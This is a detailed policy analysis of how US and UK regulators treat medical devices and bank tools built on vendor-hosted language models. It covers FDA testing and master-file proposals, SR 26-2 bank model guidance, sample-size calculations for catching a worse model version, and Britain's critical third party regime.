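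The manufacturer would fix its methods, scoring and pass marks before the test. Any person or language model judging the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. This is a sensible precaution, because related models may have the same weaknesses. Arnold & Porter adds that the FDA is considering whether outside organisations could run some of the testing and maintain the test data.

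Innolitics welcomes the idea of a common exam, which would let reviewers compare scores across products. But the text used to train a foundation model may include the exam, in which case a device can score well because its model was trained on the answers. The FDA recognises this problem, known as data contamination, in publicly available benchmarks. An outside organisation could keep the questions secret, but each test through a hosted model sends them to the provider's servers.

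The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks that the device performs in real or realistic use. The FDA describes five ways to do it. The triage maker could run the device on messages from past patients. It could run the device silently behind a live telephone service while nurses give the advice, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. It could hire actors to play patients, or ask clinicians to judge how the device handled real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may assign them at random. The FDA says it might not need a prospective study in every case.

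Assessing a device also requires deciding what counts as good enough when a question has no single right answer. The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards are quite different, because half of all clinicians are better than the median one, and a panel that confers will probably beat most of its members. The agency has not chosen between them, and it also asks how large such studies should be.

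Critics doubt that the new vocabulary helps. Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially the same as verification and validation, which device engineers already do. Lenz also argues that pass marks should come from a specification of what the device must do, and that the FDA does not discuss how to write one for a product whose outputs vary. The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it implies something human-like and general. It wants the FDA to test devices on defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care.

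The comparison with doctors has a more serious weakness when the model is hosted. Medical licensing relies on the person who passed the exam being the one who sees patients, but the provider of an unpinned model can replace it after the assessment without telling the assessor. People's abilities also tend to be correlated, so a doctor who diagnoses rare diseases can be relied on to read a letter to the end. A language model may manage the first and fail at the second. The ten elements are a reasonable response because they test many abilities separately, but passing nine of them is weaker evidence of ability on the tenth for a model than for a person.

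### Less proof before sale, more watching after it

The FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely once it is on the market. A manufacturer might repeat the benchmark at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or look for gradual changes in performance. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, but notes that somebody would need to evaluate those systems too.

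Innolitics, which sells monitoring systems, argued at the 2024 committee meeting for requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward, and it considers this trade the most important idea in the paper. A study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and may bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has suggested a "90/10 premarket-to-postmarket split", but it is unclear whether 90% of the effort would come before sale or after it.

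 The argument is strongest for products whose mistakes are visible and reversible.

A triage device could give dangerous advice to many patients before anyone noticed. As a rough illustration, suppose 10,000 patients use it each day and one in ten writes a long message. If a new version of the model gives dangerous advice on one in every 200 long messages, about five patients a day receive it, or 150 in a month. If clinicians review 200 randomly chosen conversations at the end of the month, the chance that their sample contains any of the dangerous replies is just under 10%. If they reviewed 200 long conversations instead, the chance would be about 63%, but they would have to suspect already that length was the problem. The device also rarely records what happened to a patient who took its advice and stayed at home.

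Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar bargain before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to go through with it in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, while the proposals for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes. The current quality regulation requires new verification when a device's design changes after release, but it may require nothing when a model's performance drifts without a discrete change.

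The parties also disagree about who should do the monitoring. In comments to the FDA on monitoring AI devices, reported by Healthcare Dive, AdvaMed said that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could undermine both safety and innovation. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. That position leaves open which technology company should be responsible. The law firm Katten reads the paper as suggesting that monitoring may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. A manufacturer can monitor the foundation model's answers from outside, but only the model's provider can repair a fault in it. The manufacturer can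 only work around the fault, switch models or withdraw the product.

### A file the device maker cannot read

The FDA can learn about the model from the company that built it through a device master file. The FDA's 1986 regulation on premarket approval provided for these files, and drug regulation has a similar arrangement. Brigid Bondoc, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a company that makes gel capsules. The company doesn't want to reveal its ingredients to the drug makers who buy the capsules, but the FDA needs to know what patients will swallow.

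The supplier sends its confidential information to the FDA, which stores it in a file. When a customer wants to rely on the file, the supplier gives written permission, which the customer includes in its own submission. The FDA's reviewer can then read the file alongside the submission. If something in it is unclear, the reviewer can ask the supplier without revealing the contents to the customer. The FDA considers the information only as part of an application for a particular product, and does not approve the file itself.

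The agency now asks whether model developers and cloud platforms should file voluntarily in the same way. According to Hall Render, a foundation model file could cover:

- the model's architecture and the origins of its training data;
- supported uses, known limitations and the ways it fails;
- results on healthcare benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients;
- its safeguards, and whether logs are available for an audit;
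- the provider's commitments about updates.

A provider could write this file once for all its medical customers, and reviewers would use the same description of the model each time. The FDA would also see which submissions cite the same file, and therefore which devices might share a defect. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

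Secrecy limits how much the file can help the manufacturer. If the provider tells the FDA that its model tends to lose details near the end of long inputs, the reviewer can ask how the triage device handles this. But if the manufacturer had known, it could have designed a safeguard months earlier. The manufacturer needs the list of failures at least as much as the regulator does, and the provider has less reason to keep that list secret than to hide its architecture or training data. A sensible file might therefore have a confidential part for the FDA and another part for the provider's customers.

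If a provider notifies only the FDA of a model update, the triage maker may not know to repeat its tests. US drug regulation requires the holder of a drug master file to notify the companies authorised to cite it when the information changes. For foundation models, the FDA refers to "update notification commitments", which would be voluntary. If a provider broke one, the FDA could stop relying on the file, but that would first harm the device makers that had cited it.

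All of this depends on providers taking part, and the FDA acknowledges that they may have "limited incentive to disclose". Providers guard their architecture and training data closely. Injured patients might use a written list of medical failures in lawsuits. A provider may also worry that naming the healthcare uses it supports would express the medical intent that could make its model a device, even though the FDA says that the file would not authorise anything. In return, the provider gains some sales to device makers, who may be a small part of its business.

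Innolitics is more hopeful. It thinks providers could compete for medical customers by publishing the information the FDA wants, and it says the agency's minutes of a 2024 consultation suggested a master file for a model used as a component. Competition could work where several models perform equally well and one comes with a file, but it would work less well where one model is clearly better, because manufacturers would want that model with or without a file.

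The FDA could strengthen the incentive by regularly rejecting high-risk devices whose makers can give no assurance about the model's development, which would give those makers a reason to choose a provider with a file. Without some such pressure, providers will probably submit files that repeat what they already publish. A cloud platform could also submit its own file describing in detail how it runs the model, but it may know very little about how the developer trained it.

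### Clearing a change before anyone makes it

Even a complete file describes the model only at one moment. The FDA already has a tool for later changes, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes certain future changes in its original submission, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to Covington, the first plans date from as early as 2020, before Congress expressly authorised them in 2022.

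The plans suit a manufacturer that trains its own model. A company whose software reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it each year on images from additional scanners. The company can state which scanners it will add, how many images it will use to test each new version and what accuracy that version must reach. If a version fails, the company keeps the old one on sale.

Almost none of that applies when the provider decides the change. The triage maker doesn't know what will be different about the next model or when it will arrive, so it has little to describe in a plan. Hall Render notes that the plans cover changes a manufacturer can specify in advance, but generative systems may change in ways it can't specify. If the model is unpinned, the maker also can't test the new version first and keep the old one if the new one fails.

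A manufacturer might try to specify the test instead of the change. Its plan could let it adopt whatever model the provider offers next if the device passes the original benchmark again with no increase in missed emergencies. Innolitics' founder made a similar point to the committee in 2024, describing a change control plan as software testing in which the FDA approves the tests beforehand. This approach is attractive, but it relies heavily on the benchmark, which won't include tests for new kinds of failure that the next model can introduce.

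It also requires cooperation from the provider, which would have to run the old and new versions side by side long enough for the triage maker to repeat the benchmark and, for a high-risk device, some of the clinical confirmation. The triage maker would move patients to the new version only after it passed, and the provider would keep the old version available in case of problems. Hall Render advises companies to review their contracts for version control, update notices, audit rights and incident plans, though small companies may not get such terms.

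The FDA has not settled on a procedure for handling changes. Arnold & Porter describes a range of options, from letting the manufacturer record a change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes made by a model's developer. Kayla Cristales, an attorney at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

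### Has the FDA already cleared a language model?

While formal policy develops, individual clearances may show what the FDA will accept, as they did for change control plans. The most likely example is K253281, the FDA's 23 December 2025 clearance of a product from UpDoc, a company that uses AI to follow up with patients between medical visits. Innolitics says the clearance shows that a narrow language model function, supervised by clinicians, can get through the 510(k) process. But nine months later, the US health department's spokesperson said the FDA had authorised no generative AI-enabled device.

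The two statements can both be true if "generative AI" means something different in each. According to Innolitics, a language model talks to the patient, but a fixed protocol determines the medical content. Someone who classifies the device by the part that makes the medical decision would not call it generative AI, but someone who applies the term to any product containing a language model would. This is the most plausible explanation, although the spokesperson did not mention UpDoc or define the term. A 510(k) clearance doesn't settle whether the device is generative AI, because it establishes only that the device is equivalent to an earlier one.

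The narrower classification is hard to reconcile with the FDA's proposal to evaluate the finished device. If the conversational part records a blood sugar reading of 210 as 120, a fixed protocol will give the wrong advice even when it works as designed. Under the August paper, a manufacturer would have to test that conversation as part of the device.

UpDoc is therefore a limited precedent for the triage maker. It supports using a language model to talk to patients when fixed rules determine the medical decision and clinicians supervise. Neither account describes the FDA clearing a product in which a general-purpose model determines on its own whether a patient should go to hospital.

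## How is a bank expected to check a model it bought from a vendor?

A device maker has to satisfy the FDA before it sells most risky products, but an American bank usually decides for itself whether a model is good enough to use, and an examiner may ask about that decision later. Banks use the term "model risk management" for how they test, monitor and govern the models they rely on. These practices were developed for models that predict numbers, such as how likely a borrower is to default. Banks bought many of those models from vendors who kept the workings secret, so supervisors had a policy on vendor models long before language models were available to rent.

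### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance in April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

SR 11-7 applied the same principles to vendor models as to models a bank built itself. The bank was to require the vendor to provide evidence of how it had developed the product, test results, and a clear account of the model's limitations. The bank was also to expect the vendor to keep monitoring the model and share the results with customers. If the vendor wouldn't reveal its code, the bank was to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing an input to see how the output changes) and on benchmarking against other models. It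 also needed a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the product.

These demands were realistic for a credit-scoring model. The vendor had built it for lenders, knew which past loans it had used, and could document the model's inputs and accuracy. A bank could then check whether the borrowers in those loans resembled its own. Lenders were also the vendor's main customers, so it risked losing its market if it refused to provide this evidence. A provider of general-purpose models sells to almost every industry, so it has much less to lose if one bank refuses to buy.

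### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It counts a method as a model only if the method is complex and quantitative, and uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from data. The 2011 definition was similar but lacked the word "complex". The new definition also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't use such theories.

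The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complicated models or does business that is unusual for its size.

The guidance does not bind the larger banks either. The agencies state that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", meaning an examiner's finding that a bank has to answer and usually fix. SR 11-7 was formally only guidance too, but some banks seem to have read it as a set of requirements. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance.

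In a two-paragraph section on vendor products, the agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model, but say the principles still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The bank should also monitor the model, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and document any customisation. The agencies no longer tell banks to require evidence from the vendor, and the section doesn't mention planning for the loss of the product. A bank could once point a reluctant vendor to a passage in SR 11-7 and explain that its regulator expected the documents, but that argument is now weaker.

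For a general-purpose model, a footnote to the definition matters more than all of this. The agencies write that generative and agentic AI models "are novel and rapidly evolving" and so "are not within the scope of this guidance". Agentic AI takes actions, such as initiating a payment, as well as producing text. The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

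The credit-memo assistant from the three-firm case is therefore outside the guidance, and might have been anyway, since a memo isn't a quantitative estimate. Suppose a loan officer has both a memo from the assistant and a default probability from a conventional statistical model. The guidance covers only the probability, whose method the bank's analysts can probably explain, even though the memo may influence the decision more and nobody at the bank can inspect the model that wrote it. The boundary is harder to place if the assistant also extracts figures from the borrower's accounts and feeds them to the statistical model, because the quality of a covered model's inputs is part of its risk.

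The exclusion leaves banks without model guidance for the models they can inspect least. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes the related complaint that bankers have to sort out many of their concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. There is still a reasonable case for the exclusion. The agencies wrote their definition for numerical models, and detailed instructions for language models could have been out of date within a year. Banks might also have responded with large amounts of paperwork about things they cannot know.

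### What still applies to a language model

In the same footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, an agency can order a bank to stop such a practice. Separate safety and soundness standards call for loan documentation that supports an informed lending decision and underwriting that considers the borrower's overall financial condition. A bank would have trouble meeting either standard if it kept approving loans based on memos that left out breached loan conditions, regardless of what software wrote them.

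These powers are broad, but they work best once something has visibly gone wrong. They give the bank no guidance on how many memos to test or what to do when the provider changes the model. There is also dispute over how readily examiners will use them. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism.

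In June 2023 the three agencies published more practical instructions in their joint guidance on third-party relationships, which applies to a bank's dealings with outside companies whether or not they supply a model. It covers the relationship from planning through due diligence, contract negotiation and ongoing monitoring to termination. The bank remains responsible for the activity throughout. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a web page dated 4 November, still links to the 2023 guidance among the agency's most requested documents.

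Under the guidance, a bank buying the memo assistant should look into the software vendor's finances, security and experience before signing. The contract could require notice of significant changes and give the bank a right to audit. The bank should also consider the vendor's subcontractors, the most important being the model provider, with which the bank has no contract. The agencies recognised in 2023 that some banks lack the bargaining power to get the terms they want. Such a bank should work out what risk the missing terms create and, if the risk is unacceptable, find another supplier or do the work in-house. Very few banks could train their own language model, so in practice working in-house would mean downloading a model's weights or having staff write the memos.

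In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". This is a public call for comments that often comes before new guidance. The OCC bulletin gives only the request's subject, which is model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July the consultancy CRA still called the request "planned" in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). At that point banks could not tell whether the agencies meant to extend the model guidance to language models or write something separate.

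### Examiners have started asking anyway

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that US regulators have begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations. In September the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), so examiners may use them at many banks below the $30 billion line.

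The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order that covers the same systems as before. According to a footnote in the framework (OCC, 2026), the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the new document is "more applicable" to those that are. This fills some of the gap, but only for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

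Banks will surely still read the OCC's framework. It indicates what examiners may consider, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm also reports that some model risk principles may be "instructive" for these systems. A bank can adapt how often and how independently it checks a system to the consequences of failure, how quickly the system changes, and how much the system relies on third-party or continuously updated models. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

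The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. The OCC suggests that a simple rule-based agent allowed to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance". That is right about the agent, which could move money with nobody watching. But the memo assistant is also a drafting tool, and a lending committee may never open the accounts behind its draft. Before putting the assistant in the lowest tier because a human makes the final decision, an examiner would need to know whether that human reads anything besides the draft.

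### Britain's broader definition

Britain's model risk principles already cover the memo assistant. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published them in 2023 as Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23), and they took effect in May 2024. Their definition of a model closely follows the American one of 2011, but it allows the output to be qualitative. A system that produces written recommendations can therefore count as a model, and the principles do not exclude generative AI.

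SS1/23 sets out five principles, which cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. A senior manager has to take responsibility for the overall framework. A bank using a vendor's model should confirm that the model has been validated to the bank's own standards. It should also check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant to its business, validate its own use of the model, and monitor the results.

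On paper this is the stronger regime for a language model, but its principles apply only to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their regulatory capital, which leaves out many smaller ones. It is also unclear what it would mean to validate a general-purpose model "to the bank's own standards", because a bank has no standards for choosing a large part of the internet as training data, as it does for choosing a sample of past loans.

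The Bank of England has so far held that one set of principles can serve every kind of model. Its April 2026 response to three government departments builds on "technology-agnostic" model risk principles, according to regalert.today's summary, *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026). On the same day, deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee, rejecting the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (Breeden, 2026, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

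### Validating the credit-memo assistant

The bank might decide to validate the assistant properly because a British supervisor expects it or its own risk managers insist. SR 26-2 excludes the model but is still a convenient description of the work. It divides validation, the check that a model performs as expected for its intended use, into three parts. The bank can do much of each part without help.

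| Part of validation | What the bank can do alone | What it needs from the vendor or model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness: is the design suitable? | Alter facts in old loan files and see whether the memo changes; compare with another model | How the software divides long files; what the developer knows about weaknesses on long inputs; what financial documents it tested |
| Outcomes analysis: were the outputs right? | Have credit analysts check memos against the files | A version that stays fixed for the length of the test |
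| Ongoing monitoring: is it still working? | Sample new memos; record what staff correct | Notice of each change, and access to the old version for comparison |

**Conceptual soundness** is the hardest of these for an outsider to judge. For a credit score, the validator asks why the developer chose these inputs and this sample of borrowers, but nobody chose a language model's inputs with lending in mind. The agencies anticipate some of this difficulty in SR 26-2 and accept that benchmarking or interpretability measures may be more practical than examining a model's theory.

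The bank can learn a lot by running experiments. It could take fifty old files containing a breached loan condition, move the breach from the first page to the last, and see whether the memo still reports it. This would directly expose the fault in the three-firm case. It could also give the files to a model from another provider. If the two memos differ, an analyst can check the points where they differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have been trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistake.

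Experiments can't give the bank a reason to expect good behaviour on files unlike those tested. A statistical model with ten inputs has a limited number of ways to go wrong, but the language model might handle breached conditions perfectly and still misread accounts that show losses in brackets. The provider may have seen this error in its own testing, but the bank's supplier is the software vendor, and the provider may not have told the vendor.

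**Outcomes analysis** compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. For a model that predicts defaults, the bank waits a year or two and counts them. The method is harder to apply to a model that helps write loan memos, because whether a borrower repays doesn't reliably show how good the memo was. The model may also be withdrawn before the outcomes are known. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was available for little more than a year, so it would have been gone before many of the loans it helped write up had time to default.

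A more useful outcome to test is whether the memo reports the file correctly. The bank has the files and staff who can read them, so it needs little from the provider except a stable version of the model. The bank has to decide in advance what counts as an error. Leaving out a breached condition plainly does, but a clumsy sentence about the borrower's history probably doesn't. It should test the final memo as well as the draft, since staff may catch some mistakes. Their corrections are an easy source of data, but a drop in corrections could mean either that the assistant has improved or that people have stopped checking.

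**Ongoing monitoring** depends most on the provider. SR 26-2 describes it as a check on performance as products, clients, data or market conditions change. These are all changes outside the model, but a hosted model may itself change while the bank's business stays the same. The agencies recognise that the timing of validation depends on how often a model changes, but they don't say how a bank would find out about a change.

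They also allow a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it, provided the bank limits the model's use or watches it more closely. A bank using an unpinned hosted model would rely on this exception routinely, because each new version goes into service before the bank has tested it.

### How many memos it takes to notice a worse version

Monitoring is also limited by the number of memos a bank can check. Suppose 2% of the assistant's memos contain a serious error, and the provider's new version raises this to 3%, a 50% increase. If the bank checks 1,000 memos from each version, using different loan files for each, it would expect to find about 20 memos with serious errors from the old version and 30 from the new one.

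Chance alone can produce a gap of that size. The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error, which for the difference between two error rates is

*√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the error rates and *n* is the number of memos from each version. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03 and 1,000 memos each, it comes to about 0.0070, or 0.7 percentage points. The real difference of one percentage point is therefore only about 1.4 standard errors. A conventional test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, needs a difference of 1.96. The bank would have roughly a 30% chance of detecting the decline and a 70% chance of concluding that it had found no significant change.

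For an 80% chance of detection, the bank needs about 3,800 memos from each version:

*n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800*

The 0.84 in the formula corresponds to the 80% chance. At half an hour to check each memo against its file, the 7,600 memos would take an analyst 3,800 hours, or about two years of work. A bank that writes 2,000 credit memos a year would need nearly two years to collect enough from one version, and the provider may have replaced that version by then.

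The bank can compare the two versions much more reliably by running the same files through both. With separate samples, one version may happen to get more of the difficult files, which adds noise to the comparison. When both process the same files, the difference between their results depends only on the files that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. There are fewer of these when the new version repeats many of the old one's errors.

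| Old version's errors that the new version repeats | Files only the old version gets wrong | Files only the new version gets wrong | Files needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as many as chance would produce | 1.9% | 2.9% | 3,800 |
| Half | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2,350 |
| Three quarters | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1,570 |

Even in the first row, the bank needs half as many loan files as before, because each file is used twice. In the last row, it needs about a fifth as many. These figures are approximate, and the bank won't know which row applies until it has tested some files.

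A bank can run a paired test even if the provider doesn't keep both versions running. It chooses its test files early, saves the memos that the old version writes and has analysts mark them once. When a new version arrives, the bank runs the same files again and marks only the new memos. With 1,570 files at half an hour each, that is about 785 hours of marking per update. The bank still has to know that the version has changed. A language model may also write two different memos from the same file even when nothing has changed, and the bank has to allow for this because it adds back some of the noise that pairing removes. Saved memos don't help if the bank later thinks of a new kind of file to test, since the old version may no longer exist.

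Information from the provider could save a bank more work than any statistical method. Suppose the error rate has risen from 2% to 12% in the longest tenth of files and stayed at 2% in the rest. The overall rate still goes from 2% to 3%, but a bank that knew to test long files could detect the change with a little over 100 of them from each version, even without pairing. A line in the provider's release notes warning that the new version is less reliable near the end of long documents would save the bank from marking thousands of memos. The provider may not have noticed the fault, but it has far more usage to learn from than any single bank.

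### What British firms know about their vendors' systems

The best recent evidence on how firms handle this comes from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of AI in finance on 26 October 2026 (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the survey drew 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and others, 105 of them to the full questionnaire.

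Vendors supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Their share of the systems that firms rated highly material rose faster, from 35% to 53%, so firms seem to rely on vendors for important systems as well as minor ones. Generative AI, which the American guidance leaves out, made up 56% of all reported systems.

Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to the Chinese news service Phoenix (凤凰网财经, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). Relying on assurances isn't necessarily careless. A supplier might provide an independent auditor's report on its security, which is more than most banks could establish alone. But a security report wouldn't show whether the assistant notices a breached loan condition on page 60.

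The 2024 survey results were broadly similar. Tech Monitor reported that 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used and 46% said they only partially understood it, with the gap largest at firms relying on third-party systems. The questions differ, so the two surveys' figures don't establish a trend.

Of the firms that answered the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews, as DIGIT also notes. Suppliers are part of the difficulty of checking systems, since 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on their use of third-party AI.

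All these figures need some caution. The survey was voluntary, as Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon noted when it opened, and firms reported on themselves. Firms with something to boast about may have been more likely to reply, in which case the average firm knows even less about its vendors than the results suggest. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participants rather than the whole industry, and warn that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparisons with earlier years. The percentages of systems also count every system equally, whether it drafts emails or assesses mortgages.

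Suppliers are concentrated as well. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of such relationships that firms reported. In 2024 the top three accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers but only 44% of model providers, according to *BoE/FCA*, a note by the law firm CMS. The cloud figure doesn't show how many firms depend on the same model, partly because one cloud company may offer models from several developers. Firms that share a model would each have to assemble and mark their own 1,570 files to discover the same decline, unless a supervisor could ask the provider once on behalf of them all.

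## Can financial regulators supervise the supplier directly?

In Britain, regulators can question a supplier once on behalf of every bank that uses it, but only after the Treasury has designated the supplier as a critical third party. Parliament created this power in 2023, after the Bank of England had worried for years about how many financial firms depended on a few cloud companies. The Treasury made its first designations in July 2026 and had named nine suppliers by the end of November. Four belong to groups that rent out general-purpose models (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle), but none is a specialist model company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

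### How the Treasury chooses a supplier

Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which Parliament amended to create the regime, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption in the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury has to consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. A threat to confidence is enough, so the Treasury doesn't have to show that a bank might collapse.

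The Treasury normally acts on a recommendation from the three financial regulators: the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA. *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (Bank of England, 2024) sets out their criteria. The regulators look first at concentration, meaning how much of the financial sector relies on the supplier, so a supplier that is indispensable to one bank is not necessarily systemic. They then consider whether trouble with the service could spread through the financial system, and whether firms could switch quickly to a substitute.

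A designation takes about six months, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), and the supplier usually has three of those months to make its case in writing. Parliament doesn't debate or approve the designation. The Treasury designates a whole company, but most of the regulators' rules apply only to the services that the Treasury tells the company by letter are material.

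### What regulators can demand

The three regulators have issued substantively identical rules, which they explain in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024). Each year a designated supplier must assess its own compliance and report to the regulators. It must also test whether its services could survive severe but plausible disruptions, and rehearse its response to a serious incident every two years. Within twelve months of designation, it must map the technology and suppliers behind each systemic service. The regulators list AI models among the things it might map.

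The most useful rule for a general-purpose model covers changes to the service. Before a supplier changes a systemic service, it must assess the risks, then test, verify and approve the change. The regulators also expect it to tell customers in good time what will change and how this may affect them, and to plan for a change that goes wrong, which may mean going back to the old version. The bank in the three-firm case would want these promises from its model provider, but may be too small a customer to get them by contract.

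To investigate a supplier, the regulators can demand documents from it and from other companies in its group, commission a report from an outside expert and, with a warrant, enter premises. They can also direct a supplier to do something, or to stop doing it, if they consider this necessary or expedient for their objectives. A regulator could therefore order a designated model provider to restore an earlier version of its model for its financial customers. If the regulator gives the order to protect the financial system, nobody can win damages from the supplier for obeying it in good faith.

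The penalties are weaker. A regulator can publicly censure a supplier, attach conditions to its services or ban it from serving financial firms, but this part of the Act doesn't let it impose fines. It must first be satisfied that a ban or condition won't threaten financial stability or confidence. The Treasury designated these suppliers because losing their services could do that kind of damage, so a total ban will be hardest to use against the most important ones. A regulator could more plausibly stop a supplier from signing new financial customers. Banks can't add much pressure in court either, because the Act's usual right to sue over a broken rule doesn't apply here.

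### Nine suppliers in 2026

For eighteen months, the regime had rules but no designated suppliers. In a January 2026 report on AI in finance, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, told the Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year, adding that "it is not clear to us why HM Treasury has been so slow". The committee also wanted the Bank and the FCA to test how firms would cope with a market shock driven by AI. A major cloud outage in October 2025 had already shown how firms depend on suppliers. It affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

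In the Bank's reply on 1 April, Breeden wrote that the Treasury could designate a provider of AI services if a failure in those services would endanger financial stability, and that officials were gathering evidence on possible designations. She made no commitment about any particular AI company.

The Treasury's main answer was the designations themselves. The UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, published on 10 July, named four companies that would come under the regime three days later:

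- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

The City minister, Rachel Blake, wrote to the committee the same day and promised further designations in a rolling programme, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the letter, *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). The FCA set out its public position in a joint statement with the Bank and the PRA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). In it Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned that one failure can reverberate when the same providers serve thousands of firms.

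On 17 November the Treasury designated five more suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock runs Aladdin, an investment management platform that many other institutions use. Bloomberg supplies market data, Broadridge processes trades, and Bottomline and Form3 handle payments. The Treasury has now done what the committee asked on cloud, but has less than a month left to do what it asked on AI.

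### Does a hosted model already count?

All four companies on the July list rent out general-purpose models through their clouds, so their designations might already cover some of those models. But the Treasury's announcement names only the companies, not their services, and Wraight quotes only a general description of the services in the November round, "certain technology platforms". Outsiders can't tell from either source whether renting a model through Microsoft's cloud is among the services described as material in Microsoft's letter.

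The regulators have said that they may ask a designated supplier about a service that isn't yet systemic but could become so "due to rapid adoption among firms". For example, they could ask Microsoft today how many British banks rent OpenAI's models through it, and how fast that number is growing. They can also directly question other companies in a designated supplier's group, which would include the Google companies that develop Gemini.

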